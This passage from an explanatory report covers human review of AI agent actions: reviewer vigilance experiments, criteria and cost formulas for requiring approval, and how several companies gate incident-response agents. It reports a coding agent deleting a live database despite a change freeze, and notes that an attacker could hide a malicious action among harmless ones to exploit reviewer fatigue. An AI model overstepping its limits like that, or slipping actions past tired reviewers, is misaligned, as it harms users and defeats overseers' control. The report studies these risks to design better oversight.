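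A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If 97 per cent of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 per cent of them. The only way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention is to secretly include commands they should reject.

Anthropic tested how well people review permission requests with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. A classifier, a separate AI model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

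These reviewers had a probability of failure on demand (PFD), a measure used in process plants, of about 0.86. The typical figure for a plant operator responding to an alarm is 0.1. The two tasks are very different, but the gap shows how far a company could underestimate failures if it applied the plant figure to an engineer who clicks through permission requests.

The testers would also have added little to the classifier. It missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them. Together the two would have caught 943, or 89.6 per cent, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5 per cent of those that it missed. The commands that the classifier missed apparently tended to be harder for people to catch as well, so the two are not independent layers of protection.

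Reviewers were also less likely to reject a dangerous command later in a session. They rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and do not track the same people over time. They also don't show whether months of experience make someone a better reviewer. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so engineers might well be more careful with their own production systems. Anthropic, which ran the experiment, had a commercial interest in the result.

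Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

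Users also turn off permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let certain shell commands run without a request, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests bypassed. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore find that its staff bypass approval altogether.

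Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of these rejections are surely about taste or priorities rather than danger, but they still show that people read a plan before they answer. Plans also arrive less often than individual requests and describe a purpose that the user can judge, which a single command may not.

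The classifier also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that the classifier let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8 to 30 per cent. In most of the cases it missed, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

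The classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in ordinary traffic. But if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about five of every six blocks are false, which is no better than the detector in the previous example. Unlike that detector's false alarms, these go to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task, so they do not reduce a person's willingness to respond. The agent turns to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

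Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is reasonable if such changes are rare and the reviewer has time to study each one, but it does not work if the reviewer has already handled dozens of other requests that afternoon.

### Do responders need to keep their skills?

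Even careful reviewers may lose the ability to judge or replace the automation if they never do the work themselves. *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to computing. Engineers learn how their systems fail by handling routine incidents. If AI agents take those over, engineers will have less practice when a severe and unfamiliar incident occurs. Kalache predicts that the average time to resolve incidents will fall, but that complex incidents will take much longer.

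A company could easily miss a decline in its engineers' skills if its monthly report gives only the average time to resolve an incident. Suppose a team handles 95 routine incidents a month that take 30 minutes each and five hard ones that take four hours each, for an average of about 40 minutes. An agent then cuts the routine incidents to five minutes, but the engineers are out of practice and now need eight hours for each hard one. The average falls to about 29 minutes even though the hard incidents take twice as long.

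Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google take almost the opposite view in *AI in SRE*. They call it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual skills that cannot scale. They expect AI coding tools to produce changes faster than people can review or repair by hand, so they think engineers should stop responding to incidents directly and instead set limits for the agents, prepare test data for them and oversee their behavior.

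There is a good case for letting some skills go, such as restarting several hundred servers by hand, but Google's plan still needs people who understand incidents. People handle the novel cases at all but the highest of its autonomy levels. Human experts also verify the most trusted data for testing its agents, and the agents learn from records of what human responders did. If nobody responds to incidents any more, it is unclear where the next generation of experts will come from. Bainbridge had the same worry about former manual operators.

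Neither side has measured what happens to responders over time. Kalache makes a forecast, and works for Rootly, which offers incident simulations with a partner. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue from the growing volume of work. The experiments in the meta-analysis tested mostly students who had used the automation briefly, so they can reveal lost attention but not the effects of years of lost practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators controlled a process more smoothly than inexperienced ones, but these compared different people rather than following experts as their skills faded. A direct test would give engineers the same simulated outage before their team adopts an AI agent and again a year later, and compare them with a team that had no agent.

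Until someone runs that test, it makes sense for a company to ask which skills it will still need when the agent fails. An engineer who is expected to take over has to be able to diagnose the fault without the agent. If the company has another safe response, such as switching traffic to a second data centre, the engineer may only need to know when to use it.

### Drills and time at the controls

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that is impractical, they need a simulator. A very simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Pictures of a control panel are enough to teach people to recognise some faults, but if a fault appears as a change over time, the simulation has to show that change as it happens.

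A software team could do something similar by giving people some of the minor incidents that the agent could handle. If the team has 100 incidents a month and ten engineers share five of them, each engineer gets one about every two months. Users would wait a little longer for those repairs. The engineers would stay familiar with the tools and the system, but they would get little practice with the rare emergencies that matter most.

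Airlines use simulators to prepare pilots for rare emergencies. Kalache notes that US captains must complete recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months, with scenarios such as an engine failure during take-off. Many pilots will never experience that failure in a real aircraft. On TransAsia flight 235, an engine's propeller stopped providing thrust shortly after take-off, and the crew misidentified the problem. The aircraft crashed 117 seconds after the first warning, although it could have kept flying on the other engine. Airline pilots train for this emergency, so the accident shows that regular drills do not guarantee the right response.

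Rootly and its partner, Uptime Labs, simulate an outage at an online shop so that engineers can practise. An engineer investigates with monitoring tools and coordinates the response, while language models play colleagues, including an impatient chief executive. After solving a real incident, an agent can also explain how it did so. Kalache considers such explanations useful but no substitute for practice, just as watching tennis does not teach someone to play.

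Bainbridge recognised that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Trainers can use events that are unfamiliar to the trainee and teach general strategies for investigating, but they should not expect trainees to memorise a response to everything. Bainbridge points out that it would be odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to be intelligent when the instructions don't cover a situation. This kind of training costs money, and the most reliable systems may need the most of it because they give operators the least practice.

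Drills mainly help people who already know something is wrong. They do less against complacency, which Parasuraman and Manzey found in experts too, so the system also has to make its failures easy to notice. Bainbridge wants automation to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse. She also wants any decisions that an operator has to check to be made in a way and at a pace the operator can follow. Slides hosted by NASA similarly recommend transparency (automation that shows what it is doing) to reduce the harm when highly automated systems fail.

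*To automate or not to automate* (2023) proposes a more radical solution, the "cliff-edge" principle. Designers of safety-critical systems would not automate a task until the machine can take it over completely, so that nobody has to supervise a machine that does most of the job. For an AI agent, this would favour a narrow task that it can finish alone over a broad one that it hands back halfway through. The company would also have to know in advance that the agent can finish the task, even when the usual remedy does not work.

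## What decides whether an automated action needs approval first?

An automated action should need approval first if a mistake could do serious harm that nobody can quickly undo, and a person has enough time and information to catch the mistake. Several frameworks from 2026 turn this idea into rules for AI agents. The rules depend mainly on what the agent may do, because a minor incident can have a dangerous remedy. The frameworks don't specify how much harm justifies making an action wait, but a company can estimate that with simple arithmetic.

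### Five criteria for an action

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five criteria for AI systems that write, defend and test software:

- *Consequence* is how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong.
- *Reversibility* is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo the action.
- *Time-criticality* compares the time available with the time a competent person needs for a review.
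- *Verifiability* is whether something independent of the AI agent can check the result.
- *Adversarial exposure* is whether an attacker could influence the information behind the action, or whether the action changes the AI system's own models, training data or detection thresholds.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important, because an error that someone can undo becomes merely a cost. Together, the criteria set the most freedom an agent may have for each action. In simplified form, the rule is:

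| Most freedom allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The machine acts alone, and people hear about it afterwards or not at all | Undo is automatic and fast, the consequence is low, an independent check exists and attackers have little influence |
| The machine acts within limits set in advance, while a person can stop it and audits a sample | There is no time for a review, and the action is reversible or verifiable; or the action fails only one of the conditions in the row above |
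| Approval before action | The consequence is high or the action is hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review |
| The machine advises, and a person decides and acts | No good independent check exists, and either the consequence is high or attackers could interfere |
| People only | Changing the requirements or the machine's limits, disabling a safeguard, replacing a model, signing off an incident |

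Restarting one copy of a web service would probably fall in the second row. The consequence is low and a simple health check can verify the result, but nobody can recover what the copy held in memory. Restarting every copy at once has a high consequence, so it would need approval if there is time. If a company applied the last row strictly, it would rule out end-to-end resolution, because a person would have to sign off even a trivial incident that an agent had fixed.

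An irreversible, low-consequence action can fit both the second and third rows, and Ghanem does not say which takes priority. The second row also covers urgent, irreversible actions if something can verify them, although Ghanem writes elsewhere that actions taken at machine speed must be reversible.

Ghanem supports the rule with reasoning and published results rather than a new experiment, and leaves each company to define "high" and "low". One of those results comes from a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Without human help, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted patches for 68 per cent of those they found, which shows how much they can do unsupervised when reliable tests exist. In another 2025 case, an AI coding agent deleted a live database after its user had declared a freeze on changes, but the data survived because the platform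 had kept a snapshot. Although it is only one case, it is a good argument for relying on the ability to undo an action rather than on instructions not to take it.

Verifiability is easy to overestimate if the checker is another AI model, because the checker and the agent may share blind spots. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. If a checker misses 10 per cent of planted errors but 30 per cent of the agent's, the ratio is three. A company that tested the checker only with planted errors would expect it to catch 90 per cent of the agent's errors, but it would catch only 70 per cent.

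### What it takes to undo an action

Reversibility is also harder to establish than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: that state was recorded in full, whoever takes the action can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. A message on a public status page fails the last condition as soon as a customer reads it, even if the company deletes it a minute later.

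A reversible action can also become irreversible over time. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then added legitimate work to it. Restoring the saved copy undid the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from those that only read information to those that nobody can undo, and have published draft labels for 536 software tools. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools with help from an AI model. Only 75 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were stricter. Some of the differences arose from unclear definitions, such as whether an automatic notification counts as disclosure. A company would therefore do better to rehearse undoing an action than to trust its label.

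### Permission and capability

How much an agent is allowed to do should depend on the risk as well as its capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil rates what an agent can do and what it may do on separate five-level scales. Reviewers choose a permitted level no higher than the capability rating, considering the possible harm, whether people can reverse the actions and who would be accountable. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the system.

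ExxonMobil keeps two of its systems one level below their ceilings. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised, but a person approves its consequential actions because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers use about 20,000 field reports a year. It is only allowed to give advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues do not compare results at different permission levels, so these examples show that a large company can use the method but not that it chose the right levels.

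Graduated approval, which recent international guidance favours, also lets a company start with frequent approvals and relax them as the agent proves reliable. Some decisions can stay with people throughout. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, for example, lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user as reasons to ask a person.

Letting an agent earn permission through a good record is sensible, but the record has to cover the kind of action being permitted. A hundred successful restarts are almost no evidence about whether the agent should delete a database. Grading individual actions, as Ghanem does, avoids this mistake more easily than giving one level to a whole application.

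### Is a review worth its cost?

The following rule is only an illustration, but it shows which quantities matter. It uses six of them:

- *q* is the chance that the proposed action is wrong.
- *r* is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches.
- *L* is the average loss from a wrong action.
- *h* is the harm that the incident does per minute of delay.
- *d* is the delay in minutes.
- *c* is the cost of the reviewer's time.

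Without a review, each action causes an average loss of *q* × *L*. The reviewer prevents a share *r* of that loss, but every action has to wait, including the correct ones. A review is therefore worth having when

*q* × *r* × *L* > *h* × *d* + *c*.

Suppose that 2 per cent of an agent's proposed actions are wrong and the reviewer catches half of them. The incident costs $20 a minute, a review takes 15 minutes and the reviewer's time costs $50. Each review therefore costs $350, including the delay. If a wrong action costs $5,000, a review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000, or $50, so the agent should act without approval. If a wrong action costs $50,000, a review saves an average of $500, so the agent should wait for approval. The two options break even when a wrong action costs $35,000.

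In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a simpler rule, which assumes that the reviewer responds instantly and is never wrong. An agent should ask a person if its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of the person's time ÷ cost of an error). With a $50 review and a $5,000 error, that threshold is 99 per cent, so an agent that is right 98 per cent of the time should ask. When the delay and the reviewer's mistakes are included, the same agent should act without asking.

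The researchers also tested when eight language models choose to ask a person. They told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then found the accuracy at which it asked half the time. This ranged from 53 per cent to over 100 per cent, so some models usually asked even when a prediction was almost certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. Newer models may behave differently, but a company that lets the model choose could accidentally change its approval policy when it upgrades. Training one model to calculate the costs explicitly almost eliminated its errors, as long as it received a figure for its accuracy. The company still has to supply that figure and the costs.

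### Rare, very large losses

The rule uses an average loss, which is misleading if a few mistakes are far worse than the rest. Suppose one wrong action in a hundred costs $10 million and the others cost $5,000. The average is

0.01 × $10,000,000 + 0.99 × $5,000 = $104,950.

A review is now worth about $1,050, three times its cost, even though 99 per cent of mistakes are too small to justify a review.

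A company could easily miss this. If 2 per cent of actions are wrong and 1 per cent of those are disastrous, a disaster happens on average once in 5,000 actions. The company has an 82 per cent chance of seeing none in its first 1,000 actions. It would then estimate the average loss at $5,000, value a review at $50 and remove the approval step. Graduated approval can lead to the same mistake if it relies only on an agent's record.

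Capping the worst loss reduces the average loss more than preventing ordinary ones. If the company eliminated the $5,000 losses, the average loss would still be $100,000 and a review would still be worth $1,000. If it instead limited the worst loss to $100,000, for example by letting the agent change only one small part of the system at a time, the average would fall to $5,950 and a review would be worth about $60. The cap would also prevent more loss than the reviewer, who would miss half of the $10 million mistakes.

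Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had no effective cap in 2012. Srivastava and Sah (2026) report in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* that a faulty software release reactivated old code, and the firm's automated trading lost $440 million in 45 minutes. At that average rate, an automatic halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $49 million. Srivastava and Sah's formula for expected loss is similar to the rule above. It multiplies the chance of a failure, the chance that it leads to harm and the severity of that harm. They use it to infer that the release had a 98 per cent chance of failing, but such a probability cannot be worked out from a single loss. The loss also nearly exhausted Knight's capital. A firm that one mistake could bankrupt should be more cautious than an average suggests, because bankruptcy would prevent it from collecting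 the savings from the other 4,999 actions.

### An urgent action that nobody can undo

When delay is very expensive, the rule favours acting without review. If delay costs $2,000 a minute, a 15-minute review costs $30,050, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong action would cost more than about $3 million. If the action is irreversible and could cost more than that, both waiting and acting may be unacceptable.

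Often the agent has a better option than either, such as a smaller step that buys time. It may be able to move some traffic away from a failing server while an engineer looks at the fault. Ghanem recommends that an accountable person approve a class of urgent actions in advance, with limits such as an automatic expiry. An agent could then block a suspicious network address for ten minutes without asking. Ghanem would not let a machine take an action outside those limits, even if there is no time to ask.

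That restriction is reasonable only if the company can survive doing nothing. A tank that is about to overflow could do so before anyone approves a response, so its owner needs an automatic trip. The rule also assumes that harm grows steadily with delay, which is not true of the tank. If the tank has 20 minutes of space left, a 15-minute review does no harm, but a 25-minute review could end in an explosion.

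### A small action repeated a thousand times

Blocking one customer's address by mistake does little harm and is easy to undo. If the mistake costs $50, a review is worth only 50 cents under the earlier figures. But if an agent writes a faulty rule that blocks a thousand customers, the loss is $50,000, and a review of the rule is worth $500, more than the $350 it costs. Reviewing each block separately would cost $350,000, so the person should review the rule instead.

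Checking each action separately doesn't work if many agents independently make the same decision. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. A price alert then prompted all of them to buy. Every order passed its own check, but together the orders averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With 1,000 agents, they averaged 48 times the limit.

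A shared running total of estimated losses kept the 50 agents within the limit in all 300 runs. Before each order, the software added the company's estimated loss after any refund or resale, and it refused the order if the total would exceed the limit. The average loss was 25 per cent of an order's value, but the software assumed 52 per cent, a level that about one order in twenty would exceed. With this safeguard, only 14 per cent of the orders in the sudden burst went through. Stopping the agents only after losses had reached the limit worked less well, and losses reached 2.2 times the limit when information about them arrived late. The running total can still fail if the estimates are wrong or if many orders lose money for the same reason.

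Counting actions is simpler than adding up their possible harm, but cruder. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes a test with 500 requests, each valid on its own. A check that ignored history approved all 500, while one that tracked it let only two run without human involvement. A limit that strict would make an agent useless for routine restarts, so adding up possible harm is better.

Errors can also build on earlier errors that nobody reviewed. In the conceptual model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this compounding can make it cheapest to review only some actions, whereas without it the cheapest policy is to review all or none. In the model's example, a company should review about a fifth of actions if the expected harm from each is a third of the cost of a review, and almost all of them if the expected harm is 80 per cent of that cost.

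### A reviewer who approves everything

If the reviewer approves everything, *r* is zero and the review only adds delay. If the reviewer catches about 14 per cent of dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the value of reviewing a $50,000 action falls from $500 to $136, below the review's cost of $350.

Sending a reviewer more requests can reduce *r*. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who made no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then became less reliable with each one. When an AI guard sent this reviewer all 125 actions in a set, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. After 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the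 time against a guard that sent most of them for approval.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the exact percentages mean little. The practical point still holds, because each unnecessary request uses up attention that a dangerous one may need. Ghanem predicts that at high volumes, checking a sample afterwards will catch more errors than requiring approval for every action, but nobody has tested this. Even if it is right, checking afterwards suits only actions that someone can still undo.

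### Losses that fall on outsiders

A company that counts only its own losses will remove too many reviews. Suppose a wrong action costs the company $5,000 and its customers $45,000. If the company counts only its own loss, a review is worth $50 and the agent should go ahead. Including the customers' losses raises the review's value to $500, so the agent should wait. The harm from delay should also include harm to outsiders, such as people living near a petrol depot, so counting them can sometimes favour faster action.

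Refunds do not fully solve this problem. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action can harm people before anyone compensates them. No refund can adequately make up for some losses, such as the disclosure of medical records. Ghanem wants the person who sets an agent's limits to be independent of the team that builds or runs it. That independence would help with conflicts inside the company, but the person would still work for the company, not its customers.

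### The same restart under different conditions

The possible loss from an automated action depends on what the action is, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) divides actions into twelve classes. Judged by its actions alone, an agent that reads data without supervision is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. An incident's severity mainly affects how much harm it does while the action awaits approval.

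An action's effects depend on the state of the system, so its name is not enough to decide whether it needs approval either. The table applies the review rule to restarting one copy of a web service. In every case, 2 per cent of proposed restarts are wrong, the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, and the reviewer's time costs $50.

| Conditions | Loss if wrong | Harm per minute | Delay | Value of review | Cost of review | Result |
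|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of spare capacity | $5,000 | $20 | 15 minutes | $50 | $350 | Act |
| Little spare capacity | $50,000 | $20 | 15 minutes | $500 | $350 | Ask |
| Little spare capacity, and users are seeing errors | $50,000 | $100 | 15 minutes | $500 | $1,550 | Act |
| Some spare capacity, and an engineer is already watching | $10,000 | $20 | 1 minute | $100 | $70 | Ask |

A company might give the same low severity to every case except the one in which users are seeing errors, but whether an action needs approval can still differ among the low-severity cases. The threshold for delegation should therefore depend on the incident, the action and current conditions. Software can update the threshold as conditions change, and Google can already switch its own agents back to requiring approval in real time.

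Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, tested a threshold of this kind. Their system, GuardedAct, tries each proposed repair on a simulated copy of the service to estimate its reach. It then calculates a score:

1 − (reach ÷ widest reach of any proposed repair) × (1 − reversibility).

A restart is rated 0.1 for reversibility on a scale from 0 to 1. If it also has the widest reach of the proposed repairs, its overall score is 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.6, so a person has to review it. If its reach is 40 per cent of the widest, its overall score is 0.64 and it goes ahead without review.

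The researchers ran 500 trials on a test application with five kinds of fault. Unchecked repairs by a language model damaged an average of 25.6 per cent of previously healthy services. For a memory leak, the figure was 35 per cent, because restarts disrupted three other services. GuardedAct reduced the average to 5.2 per cent and sent 35 per cent of actions to a person. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12 per cent to under 2 per cent, but it also increased the share of actions sent to people from 5 to 80 per cent and reduced the share of trials that recovered from 94 to 65 per cent.

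The formula compares each repair only with the other proposals, a weakness that these averages do not show. If one proposal would bring down the whole service, another that disrupts 40 per cent as much can look safe by comparison, so the formula needs a separate cap on total reach. The simulation can also be wrong if its map of how services depend on each other is incomplete.

Whether an action needs approval can also depend on what the agent has already done. A request to an outside website may be harmless at first but could leak data after the agent has read private files. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded sessions to test a rule that treats such requests as irreversible. The rule would have required approval before all 29 attack actions they could identify, compared with 18 under a rule that required it only before changes. It added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless sessions.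 All the extra detections depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the rule may work less well against other attacks.

Even a standard example of a reversible action cannot always be fully reversed. Zheng and colleagues mention saving a change to a shared code repository, which programmers can normally undo, but Waghmare and Sufi found that the usual undo command does not fully restore the earlier state if the programmer was in the middle of combining two versions. Software that cannot tell what the current conditions are should therefore ask for approval if there is time, just as Waghmare and Sufi assign any action they do not recognise to the least reversible class.

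## What do AI agents now do in live operations?

AI agents now investigate many computing incidents without help, but most still need a person's approval before they change anything in a live service. Google lets its agent act alone on minor incidents, and Microsoft sells one that customers can set to do the same.

Most of these agents work in site reliability engineering, which means keeping large online services running and automating as much of that work as possible. Engineers take turns being on call, when they must respond to pages from the monitoring system at any hour.

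### Google's five levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues set out Google's autonomy levels like this:

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve | Carry out | Handle several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Machine | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Machine | Machine | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial autonomy | Machine | Machine | Person | Machine | Person |
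| L3, high autonomy | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person |
| L4, full autonomy | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

L2 corresponds to people approving an action before the machine takes it. L3 mostly corresponds to notifying people after the machine acts, but Google's description says they are "often notified", so some L3 actions may go unannounced. No level corresponds to a veto. At L4, the machine resolves the whole of an incident that no simple playbook covers. It has to plan a sequence of steps, watch the effect of each, undo a step or try another if one fails, and continue until the service is stable.

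Google engineers use L2 partly to find out whether the safety checks work. An agent moves up to L3 only for specific, well-defined types of incident, and only after it has matched verified human responses often enough. One agent can therefore be at L3 for a stuck process and at L2 for everything else.

### How AI Operator handles an incident

AI Operator is Google's agent for responding to production alerts. It receives an alert before any person does, so the alert becomes an alarm, as process plants define the term, only if the agent passes it on to a person.

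The agent starts several investigations in parallel. It reads logs, checks the state of the servers and looks at the programs that depend on the failing one. It can also start other agents to examine one part more closely. It forms and tests hypotheses, guided by examples of how experts investigated similar incidents. Engineers can follow its reasoning and comment on each step or redirect the agent.

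Once AI Operator settles on a cause, it chooses a remedy. An engineer must accept the remedy first for critical operations (L2), but the agent carries it out alone for minor incidents (L3). The agent then waits for a set period and stops if the alert clears. Otherwise, it investigates again and looks for a different remedy. If it cannot find the cause, or the situation falls outside its limits, it calls an engineer and posts its whole investigation so the engineer does not have to start from the beginning.

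For a minor incident, this is very close to end-to-end resolution. Google still calls it L3, even though its description of L4 also includes trying a second remedy. The difference seems to be that at L3, engineers have defined the type of incident in advance.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't define "minor incidents" or "critical operations", and the line between them is less clear than it sounds because the first phrase refers to the severity of a problem and the second to the importance of an action. When a minor incident has a dangerous remedy, safety therefore depends heavily on the checks between the agent's decision and the servers.

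### A gateway between the agent and the servers

AI Operator cannot run commands on Google's servers directly. It has to send each proposed action to Actus, a separate gateway, which offers it a list of permitted tools for jobs such as moving traffic or adding capacity. Actus turns the agent's request into an exact plan and then checks it:

- A dry run predicts what the action would do without changing anything.
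- The action has to relate to an incident that is actually open.
- The action must not clash with another one already under way.
- Fixed rules confirm that there is enough spare capacity and limit the rate of actions across the whole fleet.

One example is draining a cell, which means sending no more traffic to one group of servers. If a region has four equal cells, each running at 60 per cent of capacity, draining one raises the other three to 80 per cent, and they can handle the load. At the evening peak, when each cell runs at 80 per cent, draining one would push the other three to 107 per cent. Actus would have to allow the first request and block the second, although the agent's command is identical.

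If an agent asks to act alone and Actus finds a raised risk or an abnormal service state, it lowers the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it. This is a sensible precaution for a single incident, but in a large outage many requests could drop to L2 together, when engineers have the least time to study them. Google also gives engineers a "Red Button" that can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission everywhere.

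The separation resembles the one between a plant's control system and its safety trips. A better or worse language model can replace the old one without changing the gateway's rules. But Actus mainly tests whether an action is safe to carry out, not whether it is the right one. If AI Operator misreads the logs and drains a healthy cell instead of the faulty one, the gateway would probably not prevent the mistake, because the request still relates to an open incident and the region may have spare capacity. The gateway would limit the damage, and its later check on whether the remedy worked should reveal the mistake.

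Google also requires each agent to have its own identity, distinct from any employee's, and to receive access only for its current task. An investigator can then tell which changes an agent made.

### What Google's numbers measure

Google has published two figures for how much AI shortens incidents. Both use mean time to mitigate, the average time it takes to stop the harm, whether or not anyone has fixed the underlying fault.

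The first is a 10 per cent reduction in mitigation time from Incident Hypothesis, a tool that shows the engineer one likely cause and suggests how to verify it. Google measured this in randomised comparisons between incidents with and without the tool, so the evidence is fairly strong.

The second is a reduction of about 44 per cent with Investigation Dashboards, which gather the relevant graphs, past incidents and instructions on one page. That would cut the hour to about 34 minutes. The figure covers only "supported incidents", and Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not describe how they made the comparison. Product teams have written more than a hundred automated checks for the dashboards, presumably for problems they already understood, and work on those problems may be easier to speed up than work on others. The dashboards also let engineers launch a remedy, so some of the time saved may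 come from acting faster rather than from understanding the problem sooner.

The two percentages should not be added, because both tools shorten the same search for a cause. More importantly, a person made the decision in both cases, so neither figure measures autonomous action.

Google reports only that AI Operator has run on "thousands of incidents". It does not say in how many of these the agent acted alone and in how many an engineer approved the remedy, and it gives no success rate. Google does show one case in which the agent got the cause wrong and failed to mitigate the incident. A second AI model then criticised the agent's reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it. The closest published evidence on how often an L3 action clears an incident or makes it worse comes from experiments such as the GuardedAct trials described earlier, which used a test application with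 no real users.

### An investigator that can only read

At Amazon, the team behind Kiro, an AI coding tool, has engineers take over much earlier. Its agent investigates every ticket the monitoring system opens, but it has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts, and an engineer decides what to do. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes one investigation from a Sunday morning. At 2:33, responses from one of the AI models that Kiro uses were stalling partway through. By 2:46, the agent had posted a diagnosis with links to the query behind each claim. It had narrowed the possible causes to a bug or a shortage of capacity, and the engineer only had to choose between escalating the problem and having the bug fixed.

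The investigation took 13 minutes and 35 seconds. That time doesn't show whether the diagnosis was accurate, but even a partly right one can save a lot of work when a person would still be getting started.

The agent can do much of this job with read access alone, because 96.9 per cent of its tool calls only read data. Its instructions, which include 107 playbooks for particular situations, are mostly plain text that engineers review as they review code. The agent reads a short index and opens a playbook only when a ticket matches it. For ambiguous judgements, the system queries models from three providers and collects more evidence when their answers differ.

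The agent also learns from its own work. The system condenses closed tickets into an archive, which the agent searches first in later investigations. This saves time when a fault recurs, but the agent could also treat an archived wrong diagnosis as a precedent, so engineers and a nightly program curate the archive. Somarouthu acknowledges that this process has failed before, when the part that records engineers' corrections accepted whatever text was pending.

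Kiro's agent has started to draft repairs as well, but a person has to review every one.

### From alert to proposed code change

LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for releasing software, lets its agents do more before a person gets involved. *Stories from the Factory Floor* (Salem, 2026) describes three agents that handle the work from an alert to a pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues review before anyone merges it.

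The first agent reads the logs and decides whether the alert is real. If it has at least medium confidence, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket. A second agent checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert, then approves the plan, rewrites it or passes the problem to a person. The third agent writes the code, opens the pull request and asks the on-call engineer to review it. This agent can only propose changes to a fixed list of code repositories.

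In this loop, the live service doesn't change until a person merges the fix, although the title of Salem's article calls the loop "self-driving". It is therefore a form of approval before action, and it has the advantage of showing the reviewer a complete repair and the reasoning behind it. A pull request is slower than a restart, so it suits a recurring bug better than a service that is failing now.

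Salem found it harder to pass work reliably between the agents than to get each one to do its own job. In the first version, an agent added an emoji to a chat message to start the next one. Sometimes the trigger failed, and the process stopped without leaving a record. The agents now pass work through tickets, whose status shows how far each repair has progressed.

Repeated alerts caused another problem, because the agents would have written five nearly identical repairs if the same error fired five times. The software now gives each failure a key based on its stable features, such as the service and the type of error, and checks for that key before starting work. Salem keeps repairs that a person has rejected separate from those still awaiting review by a person. If the agents confused the two, they would ignore the next occurrence of a fault that nobody had examined. Kiro's team has a similar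 safeguard against duplicates, so ten agents looking at the same incident file only one report.

The second agent may share the first one's blind spots, since Salem runs both on a "heavier reasoning model". Salem gives no figures for how often the reviewer rejects a plan or how often engineers merge the result. A real employee also had to authorise the connection to the code repository, so the records show the agents' pull requests under that person's name. Google's separate identities are meant to avoid this.

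### What the commercial agents may do without approval

Amazon and Microsoft both sell operations agents to their cloud customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced its agent as DevOps Agent and now calls it AWS Ops Agent. Microsoft's is called Azure SRE Agent. According to their documentation, the two agents have quite different powers.

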